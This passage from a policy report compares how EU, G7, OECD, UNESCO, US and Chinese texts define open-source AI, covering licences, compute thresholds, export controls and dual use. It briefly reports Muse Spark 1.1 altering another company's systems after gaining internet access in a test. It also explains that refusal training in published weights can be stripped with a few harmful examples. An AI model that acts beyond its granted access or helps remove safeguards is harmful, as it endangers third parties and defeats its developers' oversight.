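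The guidelines are less consistent about bans on harmful use. Paragraph 80 would allow no restrictions on use beyond credit and comparable terms, but paragraph 84 accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and not unfairly target particular users. A ban on building weapons would probably meet these conditions. The Free Software Foundation, the body behind the term "free software", rejects such bans as nonfree, so the Commission
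 counts some licences as "free and open-source" that the Foundation does not consider free.

The Commission also describes open-source licensing as a form of copyright licensing. This fits software well, but it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights.

Even with a qualifying licence, a model can lose the exemption if its developer makes money from it. Recital 103 of the AI Act excludes components that are sold or "otherwise monetised", which covers compulsory paid support and most uses of personal data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer also loses the exemption by letting academics use a model free while charging businesses, or by offering it only on its own website with paid advertisements. The developer may sell optional support or a premium version if the open model remains free and usable without it. Transactions between microenterprises (firms with fewer than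 ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million) don't count as monetisation.

### How the exemption ends at systemic risk

In the Act, systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. *Article 51* classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

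By a common rule of thumb, this figure is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count, so a very large model can still fall below the threshold.

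The Commission wants developers to include fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data when they count a model's training computation. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. It may leave out failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it distils into a smaller one. A distilled model could therefore be quite capable and remain below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, though the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk.

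The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The developer estimates the computation before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be long before the model is finished.
2. It may argue that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and the Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason.
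3. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If it agrees with the developer, they end when it says so.
4. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

An open-source licence doesn't help at any of these steps. A developer whose model is some distance behind the leading ones has a better argument, because the standard for "most advanced" rises as other models improve. The Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold and how well it performs.

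The exemption therefore matters mainly for models between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Models below that range usually have no duties under these rules, and models above it usually lose the exemption. The Commission must adjust the upper figure when technology requires it, but it was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026.

Developers of models with systemic risk must do most of the work of complying before release, because they cannot supervise copies on other people's computers. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply, acknowledges this difficulty and encourages safeguards before release and clear warnings to users.

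People who modify an open model rarely take on a provider's duties. The Commission generally treats them as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Even then, for a model without systemic risk, they need to document only their changes.

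### A licence that bars very large competitors

Suppose a Canadian company trains a 70-billion-parameter model and posts its weights for anyone to download. The licence lets anyone use the model for any purpose, free of charge, except companies with more than 500 million monthly users. The company calls the model open source.

The model does not qualify as open source because the Commission lists thresholds based on numbers of users as a disqualifying restriction. The company could argue that the clause is a safety term, but the clause depends on a rival's size rather than on dangerous use, and it singles out a category of users. The company therefore has all five ordinary duties, including appointing a representative in the EU.

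If the provider switched to Apache 2.0, its only remaining obligations would be the copyright policy and the training summary. If it had trained the 400-billion-parameter model, changing the licence would make no difference, because the presumption of systemic risk would apply under either licence.

Meta's Llama licence contains such a clause, and Smith and colleagues report that the EU does not recognise Llama 2 as open source. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably not qualify either, because of its revenue threshold.

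### The Act's test and the G7 tiers

The G7's two upper tiers have much stricter data requirements than the Act. The Act's exemption requires neither training data nor training code, so it requires roughly the same components as the G7's Open Weights tier. Closed developers must also publish a training summary, so the summary doesn't change this comparison. Failing to publish one breaks the law but doesn't make a model less open source.

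The G7 is stricter than the European Commission about licence terms that restrict use, because the Commission tolerates proportionate safety terms. BLOOM might pass the Commission's test even though its licence puts it in the G7's lowest tier. Both require a free release, but the Commission is stricter about money because it also looks at advertising, compulsory support and the collection of personal data.

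| | AI Act exemption | G7 Open Source AI | G7 Open Weights AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not required for the exemption | All, or information about what the developer cannot share | Not required |
| Training code | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Bans on harmful use | Allowed if proportionate | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Making money | Free release, with limits on related business models | Free release | Free release |

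The Act does well on two of the report's three tests because it names components and the guidelines spell out terms. It gives no grounds for withholding weights. Developers may publish a model with systemic risk if they meet the additional duties.

### The omnibus and enforcement in 2026

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The amendments, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave Article 2(12) and Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. They reword the rule on suppliers to high-risk systems but keep the exemption for open-source components, which still excludes general-purpose models. They also delay the main requirements for high-risk systems such as the one that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

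The omnibus also added a prohibition that does not exempt open-source developers. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification". The developer of an open image generator may therefore violate the ban if users can disable its filter by deleting one line of code.

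Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that corrective measures after misuse must be reasonable for the particular system, including how its developer distributed it, for example as an open-source release. A developer who cannot update other people's copies may therefore have less to do after an incident, but they still need adequate safeguards at the start.

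The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

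According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Commission has also opened a complaint channel for companies that build on other people's models. The channel could become the main way to test doubtful open-source claims, because a company that asks for documentation and is told the model is exempt can now dispute the exemption there.

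### Does the exemption reward open-washing?

Open-washing means calling a model open while withholding more components, or imposing more restrictions, than the label implies. Critics say the Act encourages this by attaching a legal benefit to the label.

As the Act was being completed, *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) argued that openness has many elements and comes in degrees, so a law should not rest on one feature such as the licence. The paper assessed more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation, licensing and means of access, and rated each aspect as open, partly open or closed. Many models that their developers called open source were "open weight" at best, and many developers withheld information about their training data.

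Most of the models in that study are now out of date, but later assessments reached similar conclusions. Smith and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1 reached only the lowest class of the Linux Foundation's framework in January 2025, because the company had not disclosed its training data. RedMonk's review found no leading commercial model in the G7's open source tiers.

The Commission's guidelines exclude models under restrictive commercial licences, such as Llama, from the open-source exemption, but they don't exclude models released without their training data and code. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, calls the Act's idea of open source "narrow". The Allen Institute's OLMo, which comes with its data and code, gets the same exemption as a model released only as weights under Apache 2.0 with a page of instructions, so a developer who cares only about the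 exemption has no reason to publish data or code.

Supporters of the exemptions reply that open developers need relief from paperwork. Linux Foundation Europe, which represents open-source projects, welcomes the exemptions as recognition of what open source does for research and growth, but warns that they are "not blank cheques". The practical case for an exemption is strongest for the duty to give documentation to companies that build on a model. A university group that posts weights may have thousands of users it doesn't know, no income from them and no legal department, whereas a closed developer knows its customers and charges them.

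The reward for open-washing also seems modest. A large company can afford the documentation and probably writes most of it anyway, and its most advanced models lose the exemption at the systemic-risk threshold. The company still gains the exemption for its smaller models and the prestige of a label that EU law appears to confirm.

However, the exemption depends on the licence, not the developer's size. Alibaba can claim it for a small Qwen model released under Apache 2.0, while a start-up that charges only its largest users cannot. The omnibus helps smaller firms directly by letting them file simplified documentation for high-risk systems. Similar relief for general-purpose models would reach more of the developers who need it, though it would not give them a reason to publish training data.

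## National policy: how the United States and China use the word

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, so how their governments use "open" probably affects more releases than any summit declaration. American officials use the word mainly for models whose weights people can download. Chinese officials talked about "open source" AI before large language models existed, and they usually mention security and control in the same document.

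### From shared research to downloadable weights

In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The English translation, DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), lists "Open-Source and Open" as one of four basic principles. Under this principle, the State Council wants companies, universities and research institutes to innovate together and share the results. It also wants the armed forces and civilian industry to exchange technology, and China to take part in AI research worldwide.

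The plan's openness principle does not concern model weights. Google researchers had published the design behind today's language models only weeks before the plan, and nobody yet knew what it would lead to. A factory could have followed the principle by sharing a sensor design with a military laboratory, even if the public received nothing. The plan also calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", so openness has been paired with control since the phrase was first used.

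The wording became more specific in October 2023, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The initiative asks countries to share their knowledge of AI and to release AI technologies to the public "under open-source terms", which specifies both a recipient and a kind of licence. "AI technologies" could include model weights, which Meta and some Chinese companies were publishing by then, but it could equally mean programming libraries.

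The Initiative puts "equal emphasis on development and security". Just after the sentence on open source, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objects to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, then proposes a system for testing AI according to its level of risk. The Initiative does not say whether a developer should pass such a test before releasing anything.

China published an action plan on global AI governance at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the text carried by Xinhua, opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". This wording is closer to the UN's language of digital public goods than to that of any licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already released its R1 model, so foreign readers had good reason to think of downloadable weights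 when Chinese officials mentioned open source.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces this history and concludes that the phrase now refers to open weights but retains a broader meaning. The state news agency Xinhua explained the newer sense in August 2026, describing open-weight models as open source "in the broad sense", meaning that anyone can download, run and fine-tune them, but the developer need not publish the training data, the full code or the training process. This definition is roughly what the OECD calls "open-weight", but it comes from a news report, and none of the policy texts above defines the term.

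### One line in Xi Jinping's speech

China's president attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) urges countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". This appears in the first of four "observations", which is about economic growth. In the second, he says AI must be "secure and controllable" and calls for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to prevent abuse. Near the end, he promises to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

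Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that Xi vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models, but the official English text contains no such vow. In that text, Xi names the United States only once, as the place where researchers first proposed the idea of AI, and his line about open source does not mention models.

Webster argues against treating that line as an unqualified endorsement of open weights. Xi has linked development and security since at least 2014, when he called each a condition of the other, and China's main regulation on generative AI requires "equal emphasis" on both. Quoting only the part about development therefore leaves out half of a standard formula. The words "open source and openness" also date from 2017, so their reappearance doesn't indicate a new decision about today's models. Webster concludes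 that the government embraces open models but also wants control, and has not yet decided how to balance the two.

Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, also reads Xi's line as a restatement of existing policy. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement of open models if the leadership were fully committed to them, because they are China's best selling point abroad and much of the speech was a pitch to developing countries. Sheehan adds that "openness" in Chinese diplomacy often refers to trade and investment, so only "open source" in Xi's line clearly concerns software or models.

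The terms for limits on openness are just as loosely defined. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s, "controllable" meant roughly that the state should control the technology China depends on. In the early 2020s, officials began to use it for human control over AI, and they now use it for industrial systems too. A model that runs on Chinese chips might be controllable in the 2010s sense and still behave dangerously.

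Webster's reading fits the text well, and the government's conduct is consistent with it. Officials could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but they allowed DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster infers that they did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk. They could still judge a later model differently. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already watches Chinese networks closely and the most capable models can require hardware worth millions of dollars. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seems more likely to change their minds.

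### The American definition and its four reasons

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before China's action plan and six months after President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order on AI safety. Its stated goal is "winning the AI race", according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. The section on open models, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins by defining open-source and open-weight models as those that developers make "freely available" for "anyone in the world to download and modify".

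The White House gives four reasons for encouraging them:

- Start-ups can use them flexibly without depending on the supplier of a closed model.
- Businesses and governments with sensitive data can use them without sending that data to a supplier.
- Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments.
- Open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". America therefore needs leading open models "founded on American values".

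The White House treats "open-source" and "open-weight" models as one category, which avoids the dispute over whether open-source releases must include training data. But its third reason for supporting these models depends on access to training data, which a release can omit and still meet this definition.

"Freely" is ambiguous too. Anyone can download and modify Llama 2 and Kimi K3 without paying, so both qualify if the word means free of charge, but neither qualifies if it means without restrictions. The White House does not mention licences, and the right to modify a model does not necessarily include the right to sell or redistribute the result.

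The Trump administration's AI plan lets developers decide whether to release their models, in a sentence that Interconnects' *The White House's Plan for Open Models* quotes and discusses. The government's role is to encourage openness. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support surprising because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

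### The testing framework of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, White House officials showed technology companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. It follows a 2 June executive order that provides for government access to some models up to 30 days early. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Xinhua, also citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cybersecurity and attack abilities, and that developers are to submit them voluntarily.

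The administration did not publish the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed among the unknowns which models it covers, who has a copy, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. For open models, four gaps matter most:

- **What counts as open-weight.** The United States belongs to the G7, whose ministers had published four tiers ten weeks earlier. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework uses them, or whether a model under a restrictive licence is exempt.
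- **When a model becomes open-weight.** Meta sells access to Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. The reports do not say whether a plan to publish is enough, or whether a company could offer a model on its own servers for months, untested, because it intends to release the weights later.
- **Whose models are exempt.** Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, and Xinhua refer to open-weight models made by American companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exclusion seems to include Chinese ones. If the framework covers only American models, Chinese ones fall outside it in any case. The American and British governments have still assessed some of them separately, and Webster cites their joint analysis of how well recent Chinese models can carry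 out cyberattacks.
- **What ends the exemption.** Xinhua reports that officials may later review an open-weight model whose abilities leap forward, but gives no threshold.

The exemption may have less effect than it appears to. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American ones, so most would avoid review even without the exemption. It would matter only for an open model that reached the state of the art, and officials might then decide to review that model anyway. That review would be of limited use if the developer had already published the weights.

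Under the EU's AI Act, an open model loses its exemption when it reaches the threshold for systemic risk. MacCarthy similarly wants the United States to test models regardless of how companies distribute them. During a cybersecurity test, a contractor's mistake gave Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt version 1.2 from a review that version 1.1 would need just because Meta plans to publish the newer version's weights.

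### The two countries against the three tests

| Text | Does it name components? | Does it state terms? | Does it state limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, 2017 | No | No | In part: "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | In part: "AI technologies" | In part: "open-source terms", undefined | In part: testing by level of risk, with no stated link to release |
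| Xi's speech, 2026 | No | No | In part: "secure and controllable" |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | In part: models that people can download | In part: free for anyone in the world to download and modify | No: the developer decides |
| US testing framework, 2026 | Unpublished; reportedly "open-weight" models | Unpublished | Unpublished; reportedly later review after a leap in ability |

US policy is clearer about what an open model is. The Action Plan favours publishing weights but gives no guidance on when to withhold them. Chinese policy is clearer that some limits are needed, but developers know only that the state may object to a release, not on what grounds.

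Other national texts add little. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* found no British framework aimed at open-weight models. Britain and Japan can now use the G7's non-binding tiers. India hosted the negotiations on the New Delhi Declaration, which leaves "open-source" undefined.

### A property of models, or a means of influence?

The White House defines openness as a property of a model and values it partly for how it benefits America. Its first three reasons apply equally well to a Chinese model, and only the fourth depends on the model's country of origin. For example, a hospital that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers keeps its records as private as it would with an American model. Some officials who suggested restricting Chinese open models in 2026 were therefore prepared to give up benefits the White House had praised in the Action Plan. They also had other motives, since they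 accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

Chinese officials define "openness" less than US officials do and use the term more overtly in diplomacy. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes "open source" as part of Beijing's case for its own vision of global governance. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this to Huawei's expansion in telecommunications: a supplier gives away the weights, sells the services around them, and profits from the dependence that follows.

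Weights alone create only weak dependence, however. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could switch off Kimi K3 for a company that has downloaded it. Sharma's comparison depends on the updates, cloud services or technical support that the company may still want from China.

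The June episode was also good publicity for Chinese developers. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that Z.ai released a large open model a day after Anthropic cut off foreign users. A government that wants other countries to trust its technology benefits from offering open models because it cannot take them back.

Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish model weights. Webster mentions that it draws attention from investors and potential employees, and that a shortage of chips makes it hard to serve users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets companies with more chips serve some of those users. These advantages may not last, because training is expensive and a closed model is easier to charge for.

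Beijing's support for open models appears to be conditional. The Strategist cites a Reuters report that officials had met Chinese AI companies privately to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. Trivium China reports in *Regulating open source* (2026) that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip firms about tighter export controls on advanced technology, and expects that stronger controls on the release of weights could follow. Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, says it is unclear whether the motive is safety or keeping know-how from leaking abroad. If it is the latter, the Chinese government would be restricting open models for much the same reason it now promotes them, which is that they are valuable.

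### The American argument over restrictions

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 alarmed many American policymakers. Sharma reported in September that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia and other companies had already organised a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* records that OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell access to closed models, were missing at first but signed within a day, while Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. In the copy published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argue that open weights can "extend American technological leadership". They support targeted laws and contracts against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models, but oppose sweeping limits on distillation, which developers also use for ordinary improvement and testing.

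Few influential people publicly called for a complete ban on open-weight models. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting one, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it. According to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. MacCarthy similarly calls a general ban a "terrible idea" but thinks a model that fails a safety test should not be available in either form.

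Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to open weights on economic grounds. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he argued that they discourage companies from investing in advanced models, because competitors can offer something similar for little more than the cost of running it. In his view, the state would eventually have to provide AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and that policymakers should preserve a mixture of open and closed models. The evidence from 2026 is against Ball so far, since investment in closed models kept growing while free alternatives improved. That could change if the free models caught up.

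Opponents of restrictions also cite the rivalry with China. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that limits on American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones, and that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. This is a strong objection to restricting American models alone, but a weaker one to restricting the use of Chinese models inside the United States, where the harm would probably fall on American start-ups that build on them.

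### What export controls can reach

Export controls let a government require a licence before someone sends a technology abroad. These controls work when only the developer holds the model. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a rule that controlled exports of certain closed model weights but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. In May 2025, the Trump administration began to withdraw the rule.

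The exclusion reflects a practical limit. Once a developer posts a file for anyone to download, people abroad can get it too, so licensing its export no longer makes sense. The government could instead require American companies to get a licence before posting. But an article in Just Security points out that developers would then have to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home. The controls also would not apply to a company in Beijing that uploads its own model.

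Khawam argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". One is weights that a developer has not yet published. The June directive treated access to a hosted model as another, though lawyers dispute whether using a model on an American server amounts to an export. The chips needed to train and run large models are easier to control than files because they are physical goods, but limits on chips affect every model, not just open ones.

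A licence requirement might also conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include the safeguards that speech would require. The definitions matter here because a developer who publishes weights as research data can more plausibly claim to be communicating something than one who supplies them as a working part of a product.

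### Could anyone enforce a ban?

American officials accept that they cannot realistically remove or block models people have already downloaded, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, because weights spread worldwide within minutes and "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

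MacCarthy replies that most people need a platform such as Hugging Face to find the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and the United States can regulate both. Governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people disobey. The comparison with guns is weak, because nobody can copy a gun at no cost. Copyright is a closer comparison, and decades of enforcement have made piracy less convenient without ending it.

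A government could restrict the use of a large model more easily than a small one, because large models are hard to run even though their weights are easy to copy. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an inexpensive disk. But to answer questions at a useful speed, the whole model should be held in the fast memory of specialised chips, which takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would have to rent these from a cloud company, which a government could order not to host the model. A model with a few billion parameters runs on a laptop, so such an order would not affect it.

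Open Source For You also reports that Chinese models handle 45–46% of the business traffic on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. These customers use models on other people's servers, so they would be the easiest for a ban to cut off. Such heavy use also suggests that a ban would be costly.

A ban could therefore remove a large model from ordinary American business, but it would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group with its own chips. MacCarthy thinks only cooperation with China can solve this problem, and suggests making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, to give Chinese developers a reason to take part. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) also ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a pressing question for countries that rely on open weights to avoid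 depending on a foreign company's servers.

Any ban would also need an operative definition of "open", which neither government has published. If Congress borrowed "freely available" from the Action Plan, a developer might escape the ban by charging one dollar per download. The G7's tiers have the same gap, since they apply only to models released free of charge. Defining openness by whether outsiders can obtain the weights, at any price and under any licence, would close this gap. But that definition could also cover a company that gives copies to a hospital or a government testing institute under contract, so legislators would have to specify how many recipients make a model open and who chooses them.

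## Whether the definitions deal with dual use

A dual-use technology can serve both good and harmful ends. In export control, the phrase usually covers goods with civilian and military uses. In AI, it also covers fraud and other crime. A model that finds flaws in software helps a bank repair its systems and a thief break into them. The OECD notes in its primer that developers of both open and closed models find it hard to prevent such misuse, because attacking a network looks much like defending one. Specialised models can be dual-use too. The primer cites a 2022 study showing that people could repurpose drug-industry AI tools to help design biochemical weapons.

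Among the precise definitions of openness, only the one in the EU's AI Act depends on what a model can do, because the Act withdraws its open-source exemption from models with systemic risk. Governments have also written about misuse, often in the same documents, but have rarely explained what it means for openness.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A research paper on a dangerous method cannot be withdrawn once people have read it, but its readers still need skill, data and computing power to make the method work. Published weights supply the finished ability. So does a hosted service, but the company running it can watch for abuse, block requests, close accounts and switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, points out that developers permanently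 lose these options when they release the weights.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove this training by training the model further. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a small number of harmful examples is enough, and an attacker can get the model to write them. People can also weaken the refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary data. Removing safeguards from the largest models takes expertise and expensive hardware, but one capable team can do it and share the result with everyone.

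Customers have also overridden the safeguards of closed models, which some companies let them fine-tune through an API. The OECD observes that the company can at least inspect the training examples customers submit. The company can also fix a newly discovered flaw for all its customers at once, whereas people running their own copies of a model may ignore an update because they lack the skills to install it or prefer the old behaviour.

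A developer who is unsure about the risk of publishing a model's weights can wait and publish them later, but cannot take them back once they are out. Waiting leaves researchers and small companies without the model in the meantime, and the OECD wants developers to take that into account. Because publication is irreversible, there is a strong reason to test a model first, though this does little to justify withholding the weights permanently.

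### The OECD's misuse clauses

The OECD deals with misuse in the first half of its AI recommendation, among the principles for trustworthy AI. Under principle 1.2(b), people who develop or operate AI should adopt safeguards against "intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse" and against uses outside a system's intended purpose. Under principle 1.4, systems should not pose unreasonable safety or security risks in conditions of "foreseeable use or misuse", and people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Principle 1.5(c) adds a duty to manage risk in every phase of a system's lifecycle, including when the developer makes it available.

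Ministers added the words on intentional misuse and decommissioning in May 2024, in the same revision that introduced "open-source tools" into recommendation 2.1. They put the misuse and decommissioning wording in a different half of the text from "open-source tools", with no cross-reference. Recommendation 2.1 sets conditions only on datasets and does not mention that someone might misuse an open-source tool.

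The OECD links the two halves of its text in general terms by asking governments to carry out the recommendations in the second half "consistent with the principles in section 1". The wording supports both sides of an argument over whether public money should pay for the release of an easily misused model. An official who opposed the funding could cite the requirement of consistency with the principles. A colleague who favoured the release could answer that principle 1.2(b) calls only for safeguards "appropriate to the context", and that a clear warning and good documentation are appropriate for a research model.

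If officials read Principle 1.4 strictly, it would be difficult to satisfy for any model with published weights. The developer cannot decommission copies on other people's machines. Users can switch off their own copies, but that does not help when the user is causing the harm. The OECD asks for decommissioning mechanisms only "as appropriate", and probably had in mind systems that remain under an operator's control, such as a program that screens job applicants. Still, the principle applies to AI systems in general, and the recommendation gives no guidance on what the principle requires of a developer who publishes weights.

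### UNESCO's misuse clauses

Paragraph 2(c) of UNESCO's ethics recommendation includes dual use in a long list of ethical issues that AI raises, but does not define it.

Four other paragraphs address harm more directly:

- Paragraph 25 calls for risk assessment, and measures to prevent the harm, whenever AI might harm people, society or the environment.
- Paragraph 26 requires the choice of an AI method to be proportionate to a legitimate aim. It also reserves the final decision for a human where the effects would be hard to reverse.
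- Paragraph 27 says that developers and others should avoid and address both unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack.
- Paragraph 55 asks states to work with researchers to "investigate, prevent and mitigate any potentially malicious uses".

Paragraph 26 is about decisions that people might hand over to an AI system, such as whether to give a patient a risky treatment. Publishing weights is irreversible, like some of those decisions, but humans already decide whether to release a model, so a company that published dangerous weights after a board vote would comply.

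Paragraph 25 is more useful. A developer who follows it would assess the risk before release and take steps to prevent the harm, which could include withholding the weights. In paragraph 51, UNESCO also recommends broad testing of systems that may threaten human rights "before releasing them in the market". Together, these paragraphs come close to a rule for releasing models, although UNESCO does not apply them to openness.

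UNESCO's paragraphs favouring openness do not refer back to them. Paragraph 59 promotes the sharing of AI knowledge "as appropriate", and paragraph 75 promotes open data through "safe, fair, legal and ethical" sharing. "Safe" could include protection from misuse, but the nearby paragraphs are about privacy and personal data. In paragraph 27, UNESCO does connect safety with access, but it expects better access to good data, with privacy protected, to make AI safer.

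UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence states in paragraph 11 that its principles may conflict, and leaves the balance to a "contextual assessment". UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science is clearer because it lists national security among the permitted grounds for restricting access.

### The G7 in 2023 and 2026

In October 2023, the G7 leaders endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process's voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the code, companies should identify and reduce risks before and after they deploy a system, including the risk that it helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or attack computer systems. They should also invest in security to protect assets such as model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

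The G7 ministers' 2026 Vision lists weights among the elements that make an AI more open when available. The ministers write that each element a developer makes available increases the potential for "innovation, reproducibility, and resilience". This treats weights as something to share, although the G7 had described them as something to guard within the previous three years.

The two documents are compatible if they apply at different times. A developer can protect its weights from thieves while it tests the model, then publish them if the results are reassuring. Theft is harmful even if the developer plans to release the model, since the thief gets it before testing is complete. The code's request for risk assessment before deployment would cover the decision whether to publish. However, the ministers did not mention the code in the Vision or make risk assessment a condition of any tier.

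The paper mentions dual use once, in the introduction, where it lists "dual-use concerns" alongside security flaws and supply-chain risks as matters to weigh when judging openness. It does not specify who should make this assessment or what should follow from it. The typology takes no account of dual use, so a model gets the same label whether or not it can help someone attack a power grid.

The G7 was working on risk assessment at the same time. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that the ministers welcomed a revised framework for companies to report on how they apply the Hiroshima code. France also planned talks with the OECD and an international network of AI testing bodies on making risk assessments easier to compare. The ministers could have linked this work to the Vision with a sentence advising developers to complete a risk assessment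 before publishing weights.

### Risks from AI that is "not fully open"

The Vision's other passage on risk is puzzling. After describing the benefits of openness, the ministers call for future work on the risks of AI that is "not fully open", such as malicious use, security flaws, and difficulties with accountability and oversight.

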